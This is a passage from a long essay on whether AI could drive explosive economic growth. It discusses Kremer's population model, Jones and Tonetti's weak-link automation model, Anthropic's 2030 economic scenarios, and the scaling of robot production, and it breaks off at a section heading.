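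A steady lead of 3.8 points would make an economy only about twice as large after 20 years. The larger figure probably comes from a few extreme simulations, since in some the economy with agents ends up hundreds or thousands of times larger. The median is a better guide to the typical result, and it is well short of explosive growth. It would still pass the largest-driver test, because agents alone add more than 2 points, on top of whatever the tools add.

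The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run and how much the economy invests in computing. When agents made up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce, the lead reached 25 points or more by 2045. Sytsma assumes that developers make the agents safe and that the transition costs little, so he estimates what success would be worth rather than how likely it is.

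### Population and growth over the very long run

All these models extrapolate far beyond anything economists have measured in modern economies. The main historical argument for them is that growth has already accelerated once, over thousands of years, through a similar feedback loop.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. A larger population has more inventors, and everyone benefits from what they invent. For most of history, better technology meant more food, and more food meant more people rather than richer people. Kremer's model combines these two effects, so the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. This is the r = 2 growth law, with people in place of technology.

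Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, such as those of the Old World, the Americas and Australia before 1500. Those that began with more people later had faster technological progress and population growth. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on a single world total, but there are very few such societies to compare.

A paper by the economic historian Brad DeLong, available from Equitable Growth, gives the world population figures that Kremer used. The growth rates below follow from those figures.

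| Period | Population at the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to 1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
| 1750 to 1850 | 720 million | 0.51% |
| 1850 to 1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.81% |
| 1900 to 1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.66% |

The fit is fairly good from AD 1 onwards. Between the first millennium and the early twentieth century, the starting population rises about 11-fold and the growth rate about 15-fold. The earlier figures fit badly. A population of 170 million grew hardly any faster than one of 4 million had, and much more slowly than one of 50 million.

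The early figures are also the least reliable. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces the main long-run series back to a few shared sources, above all a 1978 atlas of population history by McEvedy and Jones. The series agree partly because they contain figures copied from one another. Estimates of world output are even less reliable. DeLong combined Kremer's population figures with output per person for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, then estimated earlier incomes from the relation between income and population growth in the modern data. His series therefore can't be used as an independent test of whether income and population growth moved together in the distant past.

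Some researchers doubt that growth accelerated smoothly. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out that people made very little technological progress for tens of thousands of years before they began to farm. Kremer's equation predicts a slow start for a tiny population, so this is not a decisive objection. But the same history also fits long plateaus broken by farming and then by industry, each with its own causes. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the data are open to reasonable debate, and that institutions may matter more than the number of inventors.

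Extrapolating the curve has already failed once. Kremer's law, fitted to the populations of 1850 and 1900, predicts an infinite population in 2000. Instead, population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent, although there are more people than ever. As people became richer, they had fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more inventors.

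Supporters of the explosive-growth argument think this break helps their case. The loop stopped because more output no longer led to more people, and AI could restart it because a richer economy can buy more digital workers. That is a good reason to think modern growth rates aren't fixed. But we can't tell from the history whether another thousand copies of an AI system would add as much to invention as a thousand more people did, and the argument depends on them adding nearly as much.

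### The strongest case on each side

In *The Great Inflection* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote the review with Erdil, debated what would follow if AI could do most or all human tasks. They counted growth as explosive only if it lasted at least ten years. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent if such AI arrived, although he concluded that anything from 25 to 75 per cent was reasonable. Clancy put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent. He pointed out that ten years of growth at 20 per cent a year would equal about 90 years of progress at the old rate.

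Clancy's best argument is that automation is not new. Machines have replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and the people who once did calculations by hand, and growth stayed at about 2 per cent. He explains that if machines take over 1 per cent of research tasks each year, freeing workers to help with the rest, and research also gets 1 per cent harder each year, the two effects cancel out and growth is steady. Automation would have to go much faster or reach every task to break this pattern. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", such as licensing rules, slow experiments and missing data, to prevent both for a long time. None of them would be enough alone, so arguing against them one at a time doesn't answer him.

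Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and forced firms to reorganise around them, while a general AI could take over many tasks at once. Companies can also expand computing power far faster than they could expand the supply of engineers to design earlier machines. Any task that still limited growth would become very valuable, so investors would pay to automate it. Clancy answered that this incentive has existed for a century, and growth has not accelerated.

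Clancy and Besiroglu disagree mainly about whether the economy will reach full automation quickly, and much less about what would happen once it did. Clancy accepts that growth could feed on itself if machines did everything, but he doubts that economic models can be trusted so far outside the conditions they were built to explain. The Y = BK example gives some support to this doubt, because its result is sensitive to one uncertain growth rate. Besiroglu's argument about general AI is harder to dismiss now than it was in 2023, because the same few models already write software, prove theorems and handle office work.

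Clancy suggested that they meet again once GDP per person had tripled, to see who was right. That would take about 55 years at 2 per cent growth and six at 20 per cent.

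## The tasks that stay human and how they limit growth

Until machines can do all the work, slow progress on the tasks left to people could hold back the whole economy. Economists call an essential task that improves slowly a "weak link".

A well-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes how Jones applies the idea to computing. A desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Jones writes that computers can invert a matrix quickly, but people still have to decide which one to invert.

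### What infinitely productive machines would add

Suppose AI became infinitely good at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. The gain would depend on those tasks' share of GDP, s, and on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, e. If e is 0.5, output relative to today is

1 / (s/a + (1 − s)/b)

Here a is the amount of work done on the tasks AI takes over and b is the amount done on all the others, both relative to today. If a becomes infinite, s/a falls to zero. With b still at 1, output is 1 / (1 − s) times its old level. Jones and Tonetti derive the general formula for any elasticity below 1:

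output relative to today = (1 / (1 − s))^(e / (1 − e))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP. With an elasticity of substitution (e) of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 per cent, which is one year of ordinary growth.

Cognitive work has a much larger share. Workers earn about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for work people can do remotely on a computer, so its share, s, is one-third. With e at 0.3, the gain is a factor of 1.5^(3/7), or about 19 per cent (Jones and Tonetti give 18). The table also includes a case in which AI becomes infinitely good at tasks worth 95 per cent of GDP.

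| Elasticity | Software (2% of GDP) | All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 95% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% more output | 11% more | 2.1 times the output |
| 0.3 | 0.9% more | 19% more | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 2% more | 50% more | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 6% more | 3.4 times the output | 8,000 times |

At an elasticity of 1, the gain is infinite in every column. Below 1 it is finite, but it rises so steeply as the elasticity approaches 1 that the choice of elasticity can matter more than any fact about AI. Spread over ten years, a 19 per cent gain would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, slightly less than the 2 points at which AI would become the largest driver. A 50 per cent gain would add more than 4 points a year, well above that threshold.

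The formula probably understates the gain, because it assumes that nothing else changes. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who do it now could move to the remaining human tasks. If they all moved and were as productive as the people already there, the labour available for those tasks would double. With the same machines as before, output would then rise by about 48 per cent instead of 19 when e is 0.3, and by 100 per cent instead of 50 when e is 0.5. Accountants would need time to retrain as electricians, so the early gain would be closer to the lower figures. The formula also leaves out any inventions that unlimited cognitive work might produce, such as a robot electrician.

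### How easily tasks replace one another

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, which they infer from how easily machines in general replace workers in general. A review of many studies by Gechert and colleagues supports an average of 0.3 for this broader elasticity, but two newer studies found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates, because firms can reassign tasks from workers to machines, which makes it easier to substitute capital for labour than one task for another. With an upper limit of 0.7, however, the elasticity between tasks could still be 0.6, at which infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by 84 per cent.

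Their other evidence comes from spending on computers. Computers' share of income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though chips have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. An elasticity below 1 would produce this decline, because when computing gets cheaper, buyers use more of it, but not enough to stop their spending on it from falling as a share of income.

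This is useful evidence because it concerns the technology that AI runs on. But until recently computers could do only a narrow range of tasks, and a system that can do most office jobs may replace other inputs more easily. If computing's share of income started to rise while its price kept falling, faster growth would be more likely, because either the elasticity would be higher than Jones and Tonetti think or computers would be taking over new tasks quickly.

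Studies of occupations give a wider range. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 in their scenarios for 2030, a value that comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates are above 1.

The range matters even more for very large changes. *Comment on Barnett 2025* discusses an estimate of how much output would rise if the remote workforce became a thousand times larger. With an elasticity of 0.5 between remote and other work, output would rise by a factor of between 1.5 and 3, depending on how many workers changed jobs. With an elasticity of 10, it would rise 300-fold. According to the critique, however, economists have observed only small changes in the amount of remote work. Even if remote work replaces other work easily now, the elasticity could fall quickly as remote work became abundant. For example, a building firm can replace some site visits with video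 calls, but it still needs workers on site to pour concrete.

Most of this evidence points to an elasticity below 1 for changes of the size economists have observed. It doesn't show what the elasticity would be if AI could do a third of the economy's work almost for free.

### What automation has done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also tried to measure how much of past US growth came from automation, which required knowing what share of tasks machines did in each decade. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They call the result a "heroic measurement".

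The tool first listed at least 100 essential tasks for an industry, such as assembling engines or installing windscreens in car-making. Each had to be a task that people could do and that existed both in 1950 and today. The tool then estimated how far the industry had automated each task by a given year. For US private business as a whole, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. On average, they took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

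In the model, a firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch saves almost nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than a worker would. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if machines had improved as they did but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, total factor productivity would have grown 87 per cent less. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed list of tasks, but the tasks left to people would have limited overall growth.

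This result means that very good machines add little if they cannot take on new tasks, but also that growth should rise if AI takes over tasks faster than earlier machines did.

The 87 per cent figure is rough. It falls to 57 per cent if the elasticity is 0.1, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, attributes only around half of past growth to automation. The larger problem is that the estimate depends on ChatGPT's answers. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary.

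### Two simulations of slow acceleration

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. In what they call a flywheel, automation raises output, part of the output pays for research, and the new ideas improve the machines, which then take over more tasks. They ran the model once with machines improving as fast as they have in US business as a whole, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

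Jones and Tonetti project that, if past patterns continue, growth will rise from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 would be 13 per cent higher than if growth stayed at 2 per cent. In an earlier version of their paper, they put the gain in output by 2060 at 19 per cent, but growth also accelerated slowly in that version.

They also varied how automation ends. Machines eventually do every task in one case, people always keep 3 per cent of tasks in another, and in a middle case the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. These assumptions lead to completely different economies in the distant future, but GDP follows almost the same path in all three cases for the next 75 years, so GDP data from this century could not show which assumption is true.

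The slow simulation is closer to explosive growth than its numbers suggest. In the middle case, its long-run growth rate is

Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the flywheel. With Φ at 0.95 and n at 1 per cent, the economy eventually grows by 19 per cent a year. It takes a very long time to get there because human tasks keep limiting output along the way. If Φ is 1 or more and the population is growing, the formula no longer gives a steady rate and growth explodes. No measurement of past automation is precise enough to tell 0.95 from 1. The model therefore gives much better support for slow acceleration over the next few decades than for any limit on growth in the long run.

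In the simulation based on the computer industry, Φ is about 2. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite by about 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. If they keep 3 per cent, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the model sets at 0.5 per cent a year.

The US economy is growing at about half the simulation's starting rate, so it is already behind this path. The simulation is also optimistic in applying the computer industry's record to every machine, since boilers and cranes have not improved like chips. Newer results are somewhat faster, with growth in the simulation reaching 13 per cent by 2040 in Jones's slides from May 2026. He summed up the work by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly", and added that he expects AI to change the world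 much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Jones also uses weak links to explain how AI affects jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they could. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, and when a machine speeds up that part, the rest becomes more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a self-driving car does the whole job. Workers can therefore gain as AI takes over more of their job, then lose when it takes over the last part.

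### What the critics dispute

Cunningham accepts that weak links limit growth but doesn't think this is an argument about AGI. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task a person can do, including physical tasks through a robot, so AGI has not arrived if people still have to do an essential task. Economists who predict modest growth must therefore believe that AGI is decades away, and he wants to know why they are confident of that.

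The logic is sound, but much of the disagreement disappears if AGI is defined to cover only cognitive work. Such AGI could exist while the work of builders and nurses still limited output. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, it could make the economy perhaps a fifth or a half larger without causing explosive growth. For growth to explode, machines would also have to do nearly all the physical work or invent ways to make it unnecessary.

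People might keep doing some tasks that machines could do as well, because customers prefer a person. Cunningham argues that this would keep some people employed without limiting the output of everything else. He also doubts that the preference is strong, because people used to pay local tailors and musicians and now mostly buy factory-made clothes and listen to recordings.

His example of recordings also suggests how the elasticity might rise over time. A concert hall needs musicians for live music, however good its loudspeakers are. Once people accept recordings at home, a few musicians can serve millions of listeners. Over a year, firms are mostly stuck with their existing methods, but over decades they can redesign production to need less of the scarce work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people can invent new ways to do old tasks, as when a satellite-guided tractor replaced an ox and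 plough. Jones and Tonetti treat such changes as automation and keep the elasticity at 0.3, which leaves open how fast firms can redesign their work.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the model assumes too little change here because its new ideas improve machines in general, while real investors would aim their research at the tasks that hold back output. Besiroglu made much the same argument in his debate with Clancy. Clancy replied that investors have had this incentive for a century and growth has not sped up, an objection that also applies to Coey's argument.

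Coey also points out that the model treats all ideas alike and cannot represent AI that improves AI. He suggests adding digital workers that companies can multiply by investing in them. These workers would help with tasks that software can do, but would not by themselves relieve a shortage of plumbers.

A more damaging objection is that AI could also make people better at the tasks they still do. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this out. They assume that people improve at these tasks by only 0.5 per cent a year, a figure they chose by "introspection". Coey argues that people and machines often work on a bottleneck task together. An electrician who points a camera at a fuse box and gets a diagnosis from an AI system might finish in half the time. If AI helped like this with most of the remaining human work, the weak links would improve too, and the simulations would be too pessimistic.

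Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them, so we do not know how much faster growth would be with all of them included.

The Bayesian Investor blogger disputes the pace of automation. He says the latest version of the model uses an elasticity of only 0.2, but that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that learns many kinds of task. He expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

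Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks they think people will keep for at least several decades, such as helping a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. The blogger expects machines to beat people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. His main evidence is rapid progress on computer tasks, which he expects to carry over to physical ones. This is still an extrapolation, and his growth forecast depends heavily on it. His argument against projecting the historical rate of automation into the future is stronger. At that rate, machines would take over 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year and need almost 40 years to go from 81 to 90 per cent of all tasks, but AI has already taken over much of the coding at leading AI companies in far less time.

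### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the report behind Clark's figure, combines weak links with much faster automation. Jones helped write both this report, which includes a scenario with 15 per cent growth in 2030, and a simulation with 2.5 per cent growth in 2075. The gap comes mostly from how fast each model assumes that machines take over tasks, though the models also differ in some other details.

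Korinek and colleagues divide workers into those with cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, and everyone else. The first group makes up about 62 per cent of workers, and in the scenarios AI affects only their tasks. Each scenario consists mostly of a few assumptions about how much of this work AI can do, how widely people use it and what happens to the workers. The table gives the values at the start of 2030, with work measured by what employers pay for it.

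| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | | |
| Share of all human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity on a task done with AI | 1.35 times | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
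| **Results** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all human work done with AI, which is 4, 12 and 30 per cent in the three scenarios. All three start from the same estimate for mid-2026. AI can then affect 14 per cent of work, according to data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, and people use it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 per cent of all work. That estimate has some evidence behind it, but the values for 2030 are assumptions.

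In the extreme scenario, AI takes over 27 per cent of human work by 2030. At the historical pace of 1.7 per cent a year, that would take about 18 years.

#### Why growth reaches 15 per cent

With research contributing so little, the gain in productivity in the extreme scenario is close to workers' share of income, multiplied by the share of work AI can affect, the share of that work in which people use it, and the gain per task measured as a logarithm. For mid-2026 this gives

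0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.45 ≈ 0.4 per cent

and for the start of 2030

0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 14 per cent

All three AI inputs rise together, so their product rises far more than any one of them. Capability and use also follow S-shaped curves, so much of the increase comes late. According to those curves, the share of work done with AI rises from about 17 to 30 per cent during 2029, which raises productivity by about 7 per cent that year. Investors also add a lot of capital to run the automated tasks, which accounts for roughly the other 8 points of growth.

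Anthropic says that the economy would double every 4.5 years at this rate. The 15.4 per cent is a continuous rate, meaning that growth compounds at every moment, so the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.154, or 4.5 years. GDP at the end of a year is 16.6 per cent higher than at the start. Growth of 15.4 per cent compounded once a year would double the economy in 4.8 years.

Growth could not stay this high for long in the model. AI can affect at most the 62 per cent of work that is cognitive, even if people use it for all of that work. Workers earn 60 per cent of income, so cognitive tasks make up about 37 per cent of GDP. With the report's elasticity of 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's formula limits the gain in output from infinitely productive cognitive work to about 60 per cent, before counting extra capital or workers who change jobs. The extreme scenario reaches about half that gain in less than four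 years, a very fast one-time rise in output that weak links still limit.

#### Why research adds little and a singularity is impossible

In the model, the share of GDP spent on research follows a fixed path and is around 4 per cent by 2030, so when AI makes the economy 32 per cent larger, the research budget grows by about 32 per cent. Because ideas get harder to find, a permanent increase of this size would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only about 10 per cent, and most of that would take decades. By 2030 the stock is 0.6 per cent larger than it would have been without AI.

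This is a cautious way to model research, because it gives laboratories a somewhat larger budget, not the millions of AI researchers that supporters of an intelligence explosion expect. More than one economist who reviewed the work told Anthropic that it may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

The model also cannot produce a singularity, because in it new ideas do not make AI better. Its user chooses in advance how capable AI will be in 2030 and how much people will use it. Korinek and colleagues say that any gains from AI improving itself are "hard-coded" into the assumption about productivity per task. Anthropic adds that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The scenario shows what such AI might do to the economy by 2030, but it is not evidence that self-improvement will happen or keep speeding up.

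#### Who gains and who loses

In the extreme scenario, total labour income hardly changes, and the owners of capital receive the whole increase in national income. But labour income shifts from workers in cognitive occupations to those in all other occupations. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, while wages in all other occupations are 34 per cent higher. Employment in cognitive occupations has also fallen by more than a fifth since mid-2026.

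High unemployment in this scenario comes partly from assumptions about how hard it is to change occupation and how slowly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that an unemployed office worker's search in another field is only 4 per cent as effective as a search in the old one, compared with 17 per cent in normal times. They also assume that wages in cognitive occupations take about a year to close half the gap to the market-clearing level. If those wages could fall at once, unemployment would be only 3.1 per cent, but cognitive workers' pay would be 42 per cent lower than without AI, a loss that would be much harder to see in the unemployment figures.

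The results also depend on how quickly investors can supply new capital. When Korinek and colleagues made capital scarcer, the gain in GDP in the extreme scenario fell to 21 per cent and the average wage ended up 9 per cent lower than without AI. With unlimited capital at today's rate of return, GDP rose by 43 per cent and the average wage by 30 per cent. Whether the average worker gains could therefore depend on how quickly companies build data centres and power stations.

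Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what they expect from AI. The typical answers imply GDP about 9 per cent higher by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. Responses varied widely, with about 30 per cent of respondents expecting AI to save no time on tasks suited to it and 49 per cent expecting it to cut the time at least in half. Some economists who reviewed the work thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

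#### What happens without robots

All three scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop in 2030. The omission is reasonable for a few years, because AI is already spreading through office work while general-purpose robots are still at an early stage, but it would matter a great deal over a longer period. In the extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive work rise by a third because physical and personal work has become the bottleneck, and every increase in those wages makes a robot that could do the work more profitable. An economy growing at 15 per cent would also have far more money to spend on building such robots.

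## Robots, factories and energy

Much of what people buy requires a person or machine to build, carry, cook, clean or repair something. About 38 per cent of US workers have jobs outside the occupations that Korinek and colleagues count as cognitive. That figure understates the amount of physical work, because the cognitive group includes nurses, dentists and surgeons, whom official statistics class as professionals. On Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, work that needs someone present earns half of all pay, or about a third of GDP. Physical work makes up a larger share of work in poor countries, and roughly a quarter of the world's workers farm.

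Even without robots, AI could become the largest driver of growth for some years, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, but the physical work left to people would limit the gain. For output to keep doubling, machines would have to do that work too, or the people doing it would have to become many times more productive.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, Hans Moravec observed what is now called Moravec's paradox: computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Like Brooks, he explained this by evolution, which has had far longer to improve seeing and moving than abstract reasoning. People therefore see and move without noticing how hard it is, while abstract reasoning feels difficult but may take less computation.

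Training data is another problem, because people have written down much of their reasoning but hardly ever record physical details such as how tightly to hold a wet glass. A robot also has to predict how the world will respond to its actions. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that dancing requires less of this prediction, which helps to explain why robots that perform on stage still struggle to put away the dishes.

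Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects AGI to overcome the paradox. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require spatial reasoning and physical prediction. He adds that the hardware is good enough, because people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s.

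He seems to be right about the hardware. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten robot control models on 18 real tasks, such as stacking bowls and hanging up mugs, with ten trials of each. Experts operating the same kind of robot arms by remote control succeeded every time, while the best model succeeded in 12.8 per cent of trials. It stacked the bowls in six of ten trials but never hung up the mugs.

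The evidence that office skills carry over to robots is mixed. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, gave ten general AI models 157 planning tasks and 182 robot-control tasks. OpenAI's Astra completed 80 per cent of the planning tasks but only 42 per cent of the control tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the best control score, 48 per cent. Models often completed the early steps and then lost hold of the object or stopped before finishing.

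General progress in AI has still helped with robotics. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with a four-legged robot. In August 2025 Claude could not do the tasks by itself, and people working with it needed 181 minutes. By May 2026 a newer Claude did all but one of them alone in under ten minutes, although Anthropic had made no special effort to improve its robotics. In separate tests, Anthropic found that earlier language models made a specialised robot controller much worse when they supervised it, while the strongest current ones help it with tasks it cannot do alone. These are the company's own results. Binder's claim also concerns AI that can do every remote job, which no current model can.

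### The industrial loop

If AI could direct physical work, it could direct the building of robots, factories and power stations, which would then help to build more of the same. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide this loop into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers, and the robots and their factories build copies of themselves about once a year.
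3. Tiny machines build structures at very small scales, which could make the doubling time much shorter.

Binder reached a similar figure for the robot stage by a different method. He started from US government tables for 2017 of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, together with tables of the equipment and buildings each industry uses. He added the robots and chips that would replace the workers, then used a method devised by von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow. Its physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

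Such fast growth would require a huge change in what the economy produces. Americans now consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. More factories would be little use without workers to staff them. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, nearly everything the machines make goes into more machines, materials, energy and factories. If people consumed half the output, the economy would double every 20 months.

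The Y = BK model gives a rough check on this estimate. With capital worth 2.5 years of output, an economy that invested everything it produced would grow by 0.4 − 0.05, or 35 per cent a year, and double in about two years. Binder's economy probably grows faster because it builds mainly machinery and factories, while ordinary capital includes many houses, which don't produce goods. The two estimates are close enough that a doubling time of one or two years is plausible for a fully automated economy.

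The transition from today's economy would be slower. Even if AGI arrived now, Binder expects total production to take several years to double, because autonomous robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. He measures physical output rather than GDP. If steel and machinery became far cheaper as they became more plentiful, GDP might grow much less than the number of factories.

In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. This case applies to the stage of building things atom by atom. Bacteria can double in under an hour, so physics allows small things to copy themselves quickly. But nobody has built a general-purpose factory that small, whereas Binder's estimate starts from industries that exist.

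### How fast robots could build robots

A simple illustration shows what sets the speed of the loop. Suppose a robot costs p dollars, lasts L years, and produces v dollars of output a year after paying for its power, repairs and materials. If its owners spend all of that output on new robots, and 1/L of the stock wears out each year, then

growth of the robot stock = v/p − 1/L

The price and output in the top row of the table come from Binder's example of a 30,000-dollar robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing 30 dollars an hour. The other numbers are invented. Growth in the table compounds continuously.

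| Price | Net output per year | Lifetime | Fastest growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $263,000 | 5 years | 857% | 1 month |
| $30,000 | $30,000 | 5 years | 80% | 10 months |
| $30,000 | $30,000 | 2 years | 50% | 17 months |
| $60,000 | $30,000 | 5 years | 30% | 28 months |

In Binder's model, a robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy takes about a year to double because it must also expand the factories, tools, materials and electricity that robots need. Robots and chips are only a small part of total output, and making them ten times as expensive hardly changes the growth rate. The value of a robot's work would also fall as robots became common.

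A shortage of a single part could slow growth much more than a high price could. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) identifies the scarcest part as the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 of them. At current output, the world's manufacturers could supply enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought reducers.

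The next table starts with 50,000 robots and applies the figures in the second row above, so the stock grows by 80 per cent a year until reducers run short.

| Year | No shortage | Reducer output doubles every two years | Reducer output stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 2.7 million | 2.7 million | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 149 million | 28 million | 2 million |

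With a fixed supply of reducers, the number of robots levels off at 2.5 million, because by then 500,000 wear out each year, as many as are built. If reducer output doubles every two years, the number of robots eventually does too, however profitable each robot is.

Reducer output will probably rise. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require the clean rooms used for chips, and Chinese firms are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think it could reach 10 to 30 times its current level if demand surged. A new factory can be ready in six to nine months in China but takes two years or more in most Western countries, though refitting a car plant is quicker.

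If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and more than 15 million unlikely. These estimates assume that ordinary engineers run the expansion and that robots don't help build robots, so AGI could do better. War production gives some idea of what urgency can achieve. Annual growth in US fighter plane production rose from 25% to 180%, but the country took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

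Even 3 million robots would be a small workforce. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people but might work 20 hours a day. In a seven-day week, a robot would then do as much work as a person does in 14 to 47 hours, so it would replace about one full-time worker at best. The United States alone has more than 60 million workers outside the cognitive occupations.

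### Robots in late 2026

Most robots at work today are not humanoid or autonomous. According to the *Press Releases* (2026) of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier, and installed over 600,000 during the year. Most follow fixed routines, such as welding the same joint on every car. At 9 per cent a year, the stock would double in eight years, far more slowly than in any version of the industrial loop. Makers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, which mostly work outside factories, and nearly half of them moved goods.

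Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from a tiny base. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year before. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026), and a third firm counted 19,100 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). The counts are close, given that the firms may define a humanoid differently.

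Counterpoint and WAM's source disagree more about what the robots are for. Counterpoint found that over 60 per cent went into entertainment, research or producing training data, 13 per cent into manufacturing and 5 per cent into logistics. WAM's source assigned more than 70 per cent to "industrial and commercial applications", but that category may well include robots that companies rent out for shows. Counterpoint's breakdown fits better with IDC (2026), which found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for over 85 per cent of deployments in 2025. On Counterpoint's figures, only about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months, a period in which factories normally install about 300,000 industrial robots. Fortune (2026) reports that humanoids are still fragile and expensive to make, and that makers lack the demand they need for mass production.

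#### What they can do unaided

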